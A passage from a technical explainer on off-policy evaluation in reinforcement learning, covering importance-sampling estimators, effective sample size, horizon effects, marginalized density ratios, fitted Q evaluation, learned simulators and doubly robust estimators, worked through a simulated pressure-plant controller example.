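| Two | 16 | 40 | 640 | 38 | 608 |
| One | 1 | 320 | 320 | 272 | 272 |
| None | 0.0625 | 640 | 40 | 448 | 28 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 758 | 908 |

The estimate is 908/1,000 = 0.908, the candidate's true value. But it depends heavily on 40 episodes, which carry 64% of the weight.

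### Ordinary, per-decision, self-normalised and clipped estimators

The calculation above is ordinary importance sampling, which is unbiased but has high variance. Each additional success after two interventions adds 0.016 to the estimate, and the number of such successes varies by chance from log to log. The standard error for 1,000 episodes is 0.096, compared with 0.009 for a live trial of the same length. About one log in six would give an impossible success rate above 1.

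The per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the actions up to that point. An action cannot affect a reward that has already arrived, so the later ratios would only add noise. The estimator stays unbiased and usually has lower variance. In the plant, the per-decision version gives the same estimate as before, because the only non-zero reward comes at the end. If the plant also gave a reward after the first decision, that reward would be weighted by 4 or 0.25 instead of 16, 1 or 0.0625.

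Self-normalised importance sampling, usually called weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes. If a log has too many double interventions, its total weight is also too high, and the two errors partly cancel. The estimate always lies within the range of the logged returns, but it is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which on average is the logging policy's value of 0.758. The bias shrinks as the log grows, to about 0.0004 at 1,000 episodes. An evaluator can also normalise the per-decision weights by dividing each one by the average weight at that decision across the log. Voloshin and colleagues found that this combination tended to do best among the four unclipped versions.

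Clipping replaces every weight above a limit c with c. This reduces variance but removes weight from the episodes that most resemble the candidate's behaviour. The table gives the average result and standard error for logs of 1,000 plant episodes. Here wᵢ and Rᵢ are the weight and return of episode i, and w₁:ₜ is the product of an episode's ratios up to decision t.

| Estimator | Formula | Average estimate | Standard error |
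|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ | 0.908 | 0.096 |
| Per-decision | (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ w₁:ₜ rₜ | 0.908 | 0.096 |
| Self-normalised | Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ | 0.908 | 0.023 |
| Ordinary, clipped at 4 | (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, 4) Rᵢ | 0.452 | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised, clipped at 4 | Σ min(wᵢ, 4) Rᵢ / Σ min(wᵢ, 4) | 0.869 | 0.017 |

Clipping makes the estimate worse here because the bias it adds is larger than the error it removes. It can help when the weights are more extreme.

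### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how unevenly the weight is spread is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with data from their earlier versions, traces this formula to work by Kong in the early 1990s. The result equals the number of episodes if all weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one episode has nearly all the weight. In the plant it is 1,000²/10,562.5, or about 95, so the log of 1,000 episodes is roughly as informative about the candidate as 95 episodes of a live trial.

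The effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision, because its formula does not include the returns. It describes the variance well only if, as the paper notes, the weights have little correlation with the quantity being averaged. In the plant example, 95 live episodes would give a standard error of 0.030, but the self-normalised estimator has a standard error of 0.023, because nearly all of the high-weight episodes end in success and their returns therefore vary little. The formula also does not account for bias. Clipping the weights at 4 raises the effective sample size from 95 to 281 but lowers the average estimate from 0.908 to 0.869.

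### What happens as the task gets longer

The weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per decision, so its spread compounds as decisions are added. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. If the factors are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight of a trajectory with H decisions is the mean squared weight of one decision raised to the power H. In the plant, the figure for one decision is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25. Under the same assumption, if the plant faced longer episodes with the same two policies, the mean squared weight over H decisions would be 3.25^H.

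| Decisions | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 episodes | Episodes needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 30,800 | 325 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 9,470 | 1,060 |
| 5 | 363 | 276 | 36,300 |
| 10 | 131,000 | 0.76 | 13 million |
| 20 | 17 billion | 0.000006 | 1.7 trillion |

Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). They added that self-normalising often reduces the variance but does not in general remove the exponential growth.

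With ten decisions per episode, the candidate would intervene eight or more times in 68% of its episodes, while the present controller does so in about 8 out of 100,000. Episodes with nine or ten interventions would make up 38% of the candidate's total, yet about two in three logs of 100,000 episodes would contain none. In those logs, the weights average about 0.62 instead of 1, and the ordinary estimate is too low by a similar proportion. Most of the other logs contain a single episode with nine interventions. Its weight is 65,536, so if it ended in success, it alone would add 0.66 to the estimate.

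The effective sample size in the table uses the true mean squared weight, which an evaluator with a real log may not know. The same formula applied to the logged weights never gives less than 1, and its result can be far too high. For a typical ten-decision log with no episodes of nine or ten interventions, it would give about 30, when the true figure is 0.76. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulation. The true variance of the weights rose from 2.8 at 4 decisions to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 decisions than at 32, because the trajectories responsible for most of the true variance were too rare to appear.

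Agents that choose from a continuous range can have this problem after a single decision. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that the weights can have infinite variance even for simple policies. For example, if both policies draw a valve opening from a normal distribution, the weights have infinite variance once the candidate policy's variance is at least twice the logging policy's.

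Importance sampling can still work over long horizons when the two policies are very similar. If the new agent intervened with probability 0.25 instead of 0.8, the mean squared weight would be about 1.016 per decision and only 4.7 after 100 decisions. Jiang and Xie express the general condition using the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. The number of episodes needed grows like that ratio to the power H, so it stays manageable only if the ratio exceeds 1 by at most an amount of order 1/H. The horizon then matters little, but the evaluator can learn only about small changes from the logged policy.

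Importance sampling can fail even when the log and the candidate have many actions in common. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested estimators on simulated robot-control tasks of up to 1,000 steps, using a log in which 90% of the actions came from the candidate and 10% were random. The estimates from methods based on importance sampling either shrank to almost zero or varied enormously. The plant example shows how both can happen. After ten decisions, the most common kind of episode has two interventions and a weight of about 0.0002, but the average weight has to be 1. Most logs therefore give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

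### A limit on every unbiased estimator

A better formula might seem to offer a way out. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that without further assumptions there is a limit to how much any formula can help. They consider environments in which the state is the entire history, so that two episodes with different pasts never reach the same state. They also assume a finite set of possible observations and actions, and a reward only at the end. For n episodes with H decisions each, every unbiased estimator then has a variance of at least

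(1/n) Σₜ E[ w₁:ₜ₋₁² × Var(V(sₜ) | history up to action t − 1) ]

The sum runs from t = 1 to H + 1, where the last state records the outcome. V(s) is the candidate's average return from state s onwards. Each term multiplies the squared weight accumulated so far by a measure of how much randomness in the environment can change the candidate's expected return at that step. The squared weights, which grow exponentially, are therefore part of the problem itself rather than a defect of importance sampling.

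If the readings in the two-decision plant do not help predict the outcome, the lower limit on the standard error is 0.0230 for 1,000 episodes. The self-normalised estimator has a standard error of 0.0234, close to that limit, although the theorem does not strictly cover it because it is slightly biased. With ten decisions, if every sequence of actions led to success with probability 0.9, an unbiased estimator would have a standard error of at least 0.34 even with 100,000 episodes, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

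Jiang and Li also show that a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with learned predictions, reaches the limit if its predictions are perfect. To do better than the limit, an evaluator must accept some bias or know more about the environment. Jiang and Li are wary of both because they think every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible. On long tasks, though, an evaluator has little choice but to do one or the other. The most widely used extra assumption is that different histories can lead to the same state.

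### Weighting states and actions instead of trajectories

Jiang and Xie illustrate the gain with an environment that has one state and two actions. The logging policy chooses between the actions at random, and the candidate always takes the first. Over 20 decisions, only about one logged episode in a million takes the first action every time, so importance sampling discards nearly everything. Yet 1,000 episodes contain about 10,000 uses of the first action, all in the same state, which is ample evidence of what it does. Importance sampling treats each sequence of actions separately, but the Markov assumption lets the evaluator combine records from different sequences when they reach the same state.

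Liu and colleagues therefore apply importance sampling to individual decisions. Let d(s, a) be the share of all decisions in which a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later decisions counting for less if rewards are discounted. The candidate's average reward is then

average over the log of w(s, a) × r, where w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

This weight has two parts, the ratio of how often each policy visits the state and the ratio of action probabilities in that state. Neither part is a product over time steps. In one of the paper's examples, the states form a circle. The logging policy usually moves clockwise, and the candidate moves anticlockwise with the same high probability. The variance of the trajectory weights grows exponentially with the trajectory's length, but both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere.

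The evaluator cannot read the state ratio from the log directly, since the log does not show how often the candidate would visit each state. It has to come from a balance equation. In the long run, a policy's visits to a state must equal its arrivals there from all states. With discounting, the equation is

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ d_π(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all s and a, d₀ is the distribution of starting states and T gives the environment's transition probabilities.

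Suppose the plant runs continuously, without discounting, and its pressure is either normal or high. Normal pressure turns high with probability 0.2, whatever the action. High pressure returns to normal with probability 0.7 after an intervention and 0.2 after a hold. As before, the controller intervenes with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.8. In a log of 1,000 decisions, the pressure is high at 400. These arrivals at high pressure break down as follows.

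| Previous pressure | Action | Arrivals at high pressure | Action ratio | Arrivals × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Intervene | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Normal | Hold | 96 | 0.25 | 24 |
| High | Intervene | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| High | Hold | 256 | 0.25 | 64 |

Let x be the unknown ratio for normal pressure and y the ratio for high pressure. Weighted arrivals at high pressure must equal weighted visits to it, so 120x + 160y = 400y, which gives x = 2y. The weights must also average 1 over the log. Solving 0.6x + 0.4y = 1 then gives x = 1.25 and y = 0.625. Pressure would therefore be normal 0.6 × 1.25 = 75% of the time under the candidate, compared with 60% under the controller. The mean squared weight of a decision, including the action ratio, is about 3.6 no matter how long the plant runs.

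### Learning the ratio when there are many states

With millions of possible states, an evaluator cannot write one equation for each, because most states appear in the log at most once and leave nothing to average. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance at each state by a test function f and average over the log. The correct ratio makes this average zero for every f, so they choose the ratio function that keeps the average closest to zero for the worst test function. This is a min-max problem in which both functions can be neural networks. The method requires a single logging policy with known propensities.

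Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that requirement with a change of variables. The starting point is that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is the frequency of a state-action pair in the log and n is its frequency under the candidate, the minimum is the desired ratio. The first term needs only logged data, but the second needs the candidate's frequencies. To avoid this, they write x as the difference between a new function ν at the current step and its discounted average at the next step, when the candidate chooses the next action. Along a candidate trajectory, each ν is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The objective becomes

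½ E_log[(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₁, a₁)]

where s₁ is a starting state and the candidate chooses a₁ and a′. The log, a sample of starting states and the candidate's own choices are enough to estimate it, so the log may mix several unknown policies. One difficulty remains, which is that the square contains an average over next states and the log usually shows only one. The method therefore learns a second function alongside ν, which again leads to a min-max problem.

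Chen and colleagues describe a family of such methods, including GenDICE, GradientDICE and BestDICE. The BestDICE paper showed that the estimators are regularised versions of one linear program, so they differ mainly in their penalties, their constraints and the variables they use to compute the final estimate. For tasks with a fixed number of decisions, an evaluator can use a separate state ratio for each stage.

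Min-max methods need a set of test functions rich enough to expose every wrong ratio. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) calls this condition quite restrictive and proposes a method without test functions. The method starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each round weights the logged decisions by the current ratio, takes the states that followed, adds the actions the candidate would choose there, mixes in some starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result with ordinary supervised learning. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the error, measured as relative entropy, by at most γ. This guarantee requires coverage, limits on how extreme the ratios are, and a class of functions that contains the true ratio.

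The idea has also spread beyond reinforcement learning. Epidemiologists sometimes analyse patient records as if they came from a series of trials. They multiply weights over time to correct for patients who left their treatment plan. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) replaces that product with a single ratio, which a classifier estimates from patients' current states. The method still depends on models of how those states develop.

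### When the learned ratio fails

The Markov assumption can be wrong, as with the earlier relief valve whose wear the log does not record. The arrivals in the table above would then reflect the valve wear that the old controller caused. The candidate would leave the valves in a different condition, so pressures would rise and fall at different rates. The balance equation would still have a solution, but it would be wrong for the candidate. Trajectory weights avoid this problem if the old controller based its choices only on recorded information. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a method that may need trillions of episodes and one whose accuracy depends on how completely the log records the state.

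The ratio can also be extreme or undefined. Nachum and colleagues assume that the ratio is bounded and that every state-action pair the candidate visits also occurs in the logged distribution. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same coverage assumption and warns that estimates can be imprecise when the agent often visits pairs that are rare in the data. Chen and colleagues call this approach "not a free cure" for that reason. If the two policies spend their time in very different states, the variance is high again, although it no longer multiplies at every step. Chen and colleagues add that a single long-run ratio cannot be used to estimate outcomes over fixed periods, such as the chance of a shutdown within the first hour.

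A third difficulty is that an evaluator has no simple way to tell whether the fitted ratios are accurate. A model that predicts rewards can be tested on held-out rewards, but no log contains the true ratio for any state. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is also no standard held-out loss for choosing between fitted ratios. It proposes rescaling an existing ratio with a single non-decreasing function, fitted to the balance condition. This can correct ratios that are in the right order but have the wrong size, though it cannot separate states to which the original fit gave the same ratio.

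### Why a high effective sample size does not prove overlap

Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the episodes in the log, so it can't be used to detect missing episodes. Suppose the plant requires one decision per alarm, and one alarm in ten comes from a faulty pump. The controller always holds in a pump alarm, the candidate would always intervene, and the two behave identically in all other alarms. In a log of 1,000 alarms, 900 have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is 900, which looks excellent. If other alarms end in success 80% of the time, the self-normalised estimate is 0.80. But if intervening in a pump alarm always caused a shutdown, the true value would be 0.72. The log couldn't be used to detect this error, because the controller never intervened in a pump alarm.

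Chen and colleagues warn against treating such a gap as a high-variance problem. Clipping or smoothing the weights can make the estimates more stable but cannot supply the missing evidence.

The average weight is a better warning sign. It should be 1, but here it is 0.9, because the candidate would spend a tenth of its episodes where the log has no data. Self-normalising hides this shortfall by dividing the weights by their average. A learned ratio that is forced to average 1 hides it too. Van der Laan and Kallus offer a version of their method that keeps the shortfall visible. It counts the candidate's rewards only until the first state-action pair that the log does not cover, and reports the share of the candidate's discounted time before that point. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the share is 0.7, and the covered part contributes 0.6 to the average reward. The remaining 0.3 of the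 time can add at most 0.3, so the full value lies between 0.6 and 0.9, apart from estimation error.

Even the average weight can fail to reveal a small gap in the log. With 1,000 episodes from the two-decision plant, the average has a standard error of about 0.1, so an evaluator could not distinguish full overlap from a log that lacked 5% of what the candidate would do. Neither the average weight nor the effective sample size would reveal that gap, even if the missing 5% contained the plant's worst accidents.

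## What do learned value models and simulators add?

Importance weights become too uneven on long tasks, and they cannot help where the log contains no matching actions. An evaluator can instead use the log to learn what tends to follow each action, then compute the candidate's value from those predictions. These estimates usually vary much less from one log to the next than weighted averages do, but they may be biased in a way that more data does not fix and that does not show up in the log.

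### Fitted Q evaluation

Let Q(s, a) be the average return from state s onwards if the agent takes action a now and the candidate makes every later decision. Anyone who knew Q could find the candidate's value by averaging it over the starting states and the candidate's first actions. Q also obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, π(a′ | s′) is the candidate's probability of choosing a′ there, and the sum runs over the possible actions a′.

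Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turned this rule into an algorithm they call fitted Q evaluation. They needed a way to check whether a policy learned from a log would respect limits, such as a 10% cap on the chance of falling into a hole in a grid game. The algorithm needs only the logged transitions (s, a, r, s′) and the candidate policy:

1. Start with any guess Q₀, such as 0 everywhere.
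2. For each logged transition, compute a target y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′). The reward and next state come from the log, but the next action comes from the candidate.
3. Fit a new function Qₖ that predicts y from s and a, using ordinary least-squares regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds.
5. Average the final function over the logged starting states and the candidate's first actions.

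None of these steps uses the propensities. In the two-decision plant, two rounds are enough, provided the state at the second decision includes the controller's first action. The first round gives these values for the second decision.

| First action | Second action | Episodes | Fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | Intervene | 40 | 0.95 |
| Intervene | Hold | 160 | 0.85 |
| Hold | Intervene | 160 | 0.85 |
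| Hold | Hold | 640 | 0.70 |

The second round averages these values, weighted by the candidate's proportions. After a first intervention, the target is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93, and after a first hold it is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.82. The final average is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.908, the correct value. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.023, roughly the limit that Jiang and Li proved for unbiased estimators.

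The plant is an easy case because the log contains every combination many times. In most real logs, a state rarely occurs twice, so the regression has to generalise from similar cases.

### Predictions for actions the log lacks

Step 2 requires the value of the action the candidate would choose next. If the log has no such action in similar states, the regression still returns a number, but it depends on the regression's form rather than on evidence.

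For the faulty pump in the previous section, the controller always held and the candidate would always intervene. Suppose the regression assumes that intervening adds the same amount to the chance of success in every alarm.

| Alarm | Action | Share of the log | Success rate in the log | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Intervene | 18% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Other | Hold | 72% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
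| Pump | Hold | 10% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Pump | Intervene | 0% | none | 0.725 |

The candidate behaves like the controller in all other alarms, where the success rate is 0.80, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.725 ≈ 0.79. If intervening in a pump alarm always causes a shutdown, the true value is 0.72. The regression is exactly right for all three combinations in the log, so no other model could have a lower error on held-out episodes. A model that predicted 0 for the missing combination would give the correct value in that case, but its held-out error would be the same, so no test on the log can show which model is right.

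On longer tasks, the made-up number spreads back one decision with each round of regression, because each round uses the previous round's estimates to compute its targets. A low regression error then shows only that Qₖ matches its targets, some of which may be wrong.

A model's average error on the log can be misleading even if no action is missing from the log, because some situations may be much more common under the candidate. Suppose a model of the two-decision plant predicts 0.70 instead of 0.95 after two interventions and is right everywhere else. Only 4% of the logged episodes have two interventions, so its average error on the log is 0.01. But 64% of the candidate's episodes would have two interventions, so its estimate for the candidate is too low by 0.16.

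### When the method is accurate

Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of fitted Q evaluation is at most

√γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [ √β × (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C/√(1 − γ) ]

C is the largest possible cost in one step, as the analysis uses costs rather than rewards. The last term comes from stopping after K rounds and shrinks quickly as K grows. The sampling error ε shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of transitions. The other two quantities, β and d, depend on the log and the chosen regression.

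β measures coverage. It compares how often any sequence of policies could bring about a state and action with how often the pair appears in the log. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock" as an environment where it can grow without limit. In such an environment only one exact sequence of actions leads to the reward. If a log comes from random choices between two actions, that sequence of H actions occurs about once in 2^H episodes, and fitted Q evaluation needs exponentially many samples.

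The remaining quantity, d, is the inherent Bellman error. For any function g that the regression could produce, the Bellman update is r + γE[g(s′, a′)], with the candidate choosing a′. If the regression can represent this update exactly for every such g, its class of functions is closed under the Bellman update and d is 0. Containing the true Q is not enough for closure, because the intermediate rounds have to fit updates of functions that are not yet correct. Adding functions to the class can break closure, since their updates must then be in the class too. Le and colleagues say that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make d very small, but that nobody can estimate d in general.

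With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the brackets is about 1,000, while the highest possible total cost is only 100C. The bound is therefore informative only when the error in the brackets is below a tenth of C, the largest cost per step. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

### Why good features are not enough

Suppose the evaluator describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, that the true Q of every policy is an exact weighted sum of these features, and that the log covers all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. With a single decision, ordinary regression would then need only a moderate number of samples. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that with H decisions, even under these conditions, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H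 samples in the worst case to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

The proof constructs an environment with m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The special state's features are the sum of m ordinary feature vectors, divided by √m. Because Q is linear, its value at the special state must be √m times the average of the corresponding ordinary values. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next special state and the other to the next ordinary state. The log covers the features perfectly because it contains every ordinary state with both actions, but it contains no special states.

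An evaluator who works backwards from the last step starts with a small sampling error in the values of the ordinary states. Finding the special state's value with the linear rule multiplies this error by √m. That value then becomes the target for an ordinary state one step earlier, and the next use of the rule multiplies the error by √m again. After H steps, the error has grown by a factor of m^(H/2).

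With m = 4 and 20 decisions, the error doubles at every step and ends up about a million times larger. The final rewards in the log are +1 or −1, and their average is either exactly zero or about one millionth. The special states give their own rewards, which keep Q linear but never appear in the log. The candidate starts in a special state, and its value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. An evaluator needs about 4²⁰ samples, or about a trillion, to tell the two cases apart.

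In this worst-case result, the log lacks the state where the candidate starts. Overlap in the earlier sense therefore fails, and the features are supposed to make up for it. Wang and colleagues also prove a version in which an actual policy generated the log, though under a weaker linearity assumption.

They identify two conditions that make the problem manageable. One is closure under the Bellman update. Their environment violates it because, although the update of the true Q is linear in the features, the update of a function that is even slightly wrong about the next special state is not. The other condition is a small shift between the log and the candidate. At each step, the evaluator compares the features of the logged decisions with the features of the states that followed, paired with the actions the candidate would take there. This comparison gives a factor of at least 1, and the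 bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors over all steps. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies to about 117, and a factor of 2 to about 10¹⁵. The evaluator can estimate these factors from the log, but cannot do the same for closure.

### Learned simulators and how their errors add up

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what the environment will do next rather than the return. As Voloshin and colleagues describe it, the evaluator uses the log to estimate the transitions, the rewards and the rule for ending an episode. The candidate then acts in the simulator, which draws a next state and a reward after each action. The evaluator averages the returns of many simulated episodes.

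An evaluator can use one simulator for many candidates, whereas fitted Q evaluation must be rerun for each one. A simulator also produces whole episodes, so the evaluator can estimate how often a shutdown occurs or how low the worst returns are. Jiang and Li note that such estimates have low variance and negligible bias if there are few states and the log contains every state and action often enough. In the plant example, a simulator fitted by counting again gives 0.908.

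On longer tasks, small errors accumulate. Suppose the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, for every state and action, and is otherwise perfect. An episode has 50 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. One can imagine the simulator and the real environment running side by side, with the same outcome at each transition 99% of the time. The reward at step t comes after t − 1 transitions, so the chance that the two have separated by then is at most 0.01 × (t − 1). The average rewards at that step can differ by no more than this. Adding up the steps gives

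0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 12.25

The simple sum slightly overstates the possible error, because two runs can separate for the first time only once. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most 1 − 0.99^(t−1), and these terms sum to 10.5. A simulator can be wrong by that amount. Suppose the real plant runs normally and earns 1 at every step, while in the simulator 1% of transitions lead to a shutdown that earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The simulated value is then 39.5 instead of 50.

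| Steps | Simple bound on the error | Largest possible error | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |

At first, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error. Importance weights grow exponentially, which is much faster, so simulators are appealing for long tasks. But the calculation assumes an error of 1% in every state the candidate reaches. A simulator with an average error of 1% on the log may be much worse in states the log rarely contains, and one wrong prediction can lead the simulated episode into such states.

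### Generating several steps at once

Some recent simulators try to reduce this accumulation by generating many steps together. They use diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to pieces of logged trajectories and teaches the network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into new trajectory pieces.

The candidate's trajectories have a different distribution from the logged ones, so the evaluator must steer the network. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, start from the importance weight. Instead of using it to reweight finished trajectories, their method changes each one as it takes shape. At every denoising step, it shifts the states and actions in the direction that increases

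α Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − λ Σ log μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here μ is the logging policy. With α = λ = 1, this expression is the logarithm of the importance weight. An earlier diffusion method left out the second term. In a small test by Goli and colleagues, trajectories generated without that term stayed close to the log, even though the candidate moved in a different direction. Full-strength steering, however, can produce impossible trajectories. Goli and colleagues therefore choose a positive λ smaller than α, which works better in practice but no longer targets exactly the candidate's distribution.

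The method's other main idea is to generate short windows instead of whole episodes. Each window starts from the last state of the previous one. A separate network predicts the rewards, and the evaluator averages the total reward over many stitched episodes. In one test, two logging policies moved through a plane in different ways, and the candidate followed one in the left half and the other in the right half. Stitching windows combined the two patterns correctly, which a model that generated whole trajectories could not do. Windows of eight steps worked best.

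Goli and colleagues also prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the window length rather than the full horizon. The bound includes the largest action ratio raised to the power of the window length, which is 65,536 for the plant's ratio of 4 and eight-step windows. The bound on the bias is smaller than the largest possible return only if the network's error on logged windows is below one in 100,000. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

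Goli and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with episodes of 768 steps, and on two simpler control tasks, with episodes of 196 and 256 steps. For each robot, the method evaluated ten candidates of varying skill. They compared it with six alternatives on the size of its error, its ranking of the candidates and the loss from choosing the candidate it rated best. By their count, it did best in 11 of 15 comparisons. Its rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

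There were exceptions. On a robot called HalfCheetah, whole-trajectory diffusion and a learned density ratio both had smaller errors. On Hopper, a one-step simulator was better at choosing the best candidate. In another Hopper test, with horizons from 128 to 1,000 steps, STITCH-OPE had the smallest error at every length, but its error still grew with the horizon.

Goli and colleagues warn that if the log lacks many of the candidate's actions, the method may generate infeasible trajectories and a biased estimate. They also say it is hard to judge whether generated trajectories are realistic when the state is complex or only partly observed. They tested the method only on control tasks. It does not carry over directly to language-model agents because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the agent itself must produce its text actions after it reads each observation.

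### Correcting a prediction with reweighted errors

A doubly robust estimator starts with a learned prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For one decision, with V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) as the predicted value of the state, the estimate from one logged case is

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − Q̂(s, a)), where ρ = π(a | s)/μ(a | s)

Jiang and Li extended it to sequences by treating everything after the current decision as part of its reward. Working backwards from the end of an episode, with D = 0 after the last decision, each step computes

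Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The estimate is the average of D₁ over the log. It is unbiased if either the propensities or the value model is right, as long as the evaluator obtained both without using the episodes being averaged. The proof also works backwards. Suppose the mean of Dₜ₊₁ in each next state equals the candidate's true value from there. This holds after the last decision, where both are 0.

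If the propensities are right and overlap holds, averaging ρₜQ̂(sₜ, aₜ) over the logged actions gives

Σ μ(a | sₜ) × [π(a | sₜ)/μ(a | sₜ)] × Q̂(sₜ, a) = V̂(sₜ)

The prediction therefore cancels out, however bad it is, leaving the average of ρₜ(rₜ + γDₜ₊₁). The ratio ρₜ converts this average from the logging policy's choices to the candidate's, so it equals the candidate's true value in state sₜ.

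If instead the value model is right, the average of rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ after any action is Q̂(sₜ, aₜ). The expression in brackets then averages zero for every action, even when multiplied by a wrong ratio. That leaves only V̂(sₜ), which is correct by assumption. Either way, Dₜ is correct on average, so the same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

The correction also reduces variance, because the large weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole returns. Even a constant prediction helps. If the evaluator always predicts a success rate of c in the two-decision plant, the formula reduces to c + w(R − c), where w is the weight of the whole trajectory. With c = 0.80, a success after two interventions has a weighted term of 16 × 0.20 = 3.2 instead of 16.

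| Prediction, fixed in advance | Average estimate | Standard error for 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary importance sampling) | 0.908 | 0.096 |
| 0.50 | 0.908 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.908 | 0.027 |
| The true Q | 0.908 | 0.023 |

Jiang and Li found a similar effect on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Even with a constant guess for each step, a doubly robust estimator was usually more accurate than importance sampling. To fit a value model without wasting data, they recommend splitting the log in two, fitting the model on one half and applying the estimator to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

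The limit on unbiased estimators implies that even a perfect value model leaves the variance that comes from chance events in the environment. Jiang and Li offer a variant for when the evaluator trusts the transition model but not the reward model. It replaces Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) in the brackets with the predicted reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state that actually occurred, which removes more of the variance but adds some bias. If the predicted transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most e in total, the bias is at most e times the largest predicted value, times the sum of the discount factors. In a test based on records of charity emails, this variant was the best estimator in every setting. The test favored it because Jiang and Li had fitted the variant's transition model in the same way as the simulator that supplied the true answers.

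### When both parts are wrong

For a single decision, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is

E[(ρ̂ − ρ) × (Q − Q̂)]

where ρ̂ is the ratio that the evaluator uses. The two errors multiply, so the result is good if both are small and can be very bad if one of them is large. The same pattern holds in the two-decision plant with a constant guess of 0.80. There the controller's true intervention rate is 0.2, but the evaluator may have recorded it wrongly.

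| Recorded rate | Importance sampling | Guess alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.908 | 0.80 | 0.908 |
| 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.80 | 0.871 |
| 0.10 | 2.938 | 0.80 | 1.209 |

With a recorded rate of 0.25, the combination is closer to 0.908 than either part alone. With a recorded rate of 0.10, it gives an impossible success rate and is further from 0.908 than the guess, so a doubly robust estimate can be worse than the better of its two parts.

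A doubly robust estimate needs only the propensities or the value model to be right, but one flaw in the log can make both wrong. In the earlier example, the human operators reacted to the sound of the valve without recording it, and the log shows a propensity of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.67 for intervening. For a policy that always intervenes, the value model predicts 0.67. Its errors on the logged interventions average zero, so the correction adds nothing and the doubly robust estimate is also 0.67 instead of the true 0.775.

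The correction also fails without overlap. For the pump alarms, the candidate never takes the logged action, so every correction has a weight of zero and the estimate is just the unsupported prediction of 0.725.

### Choosing how far to trust the model

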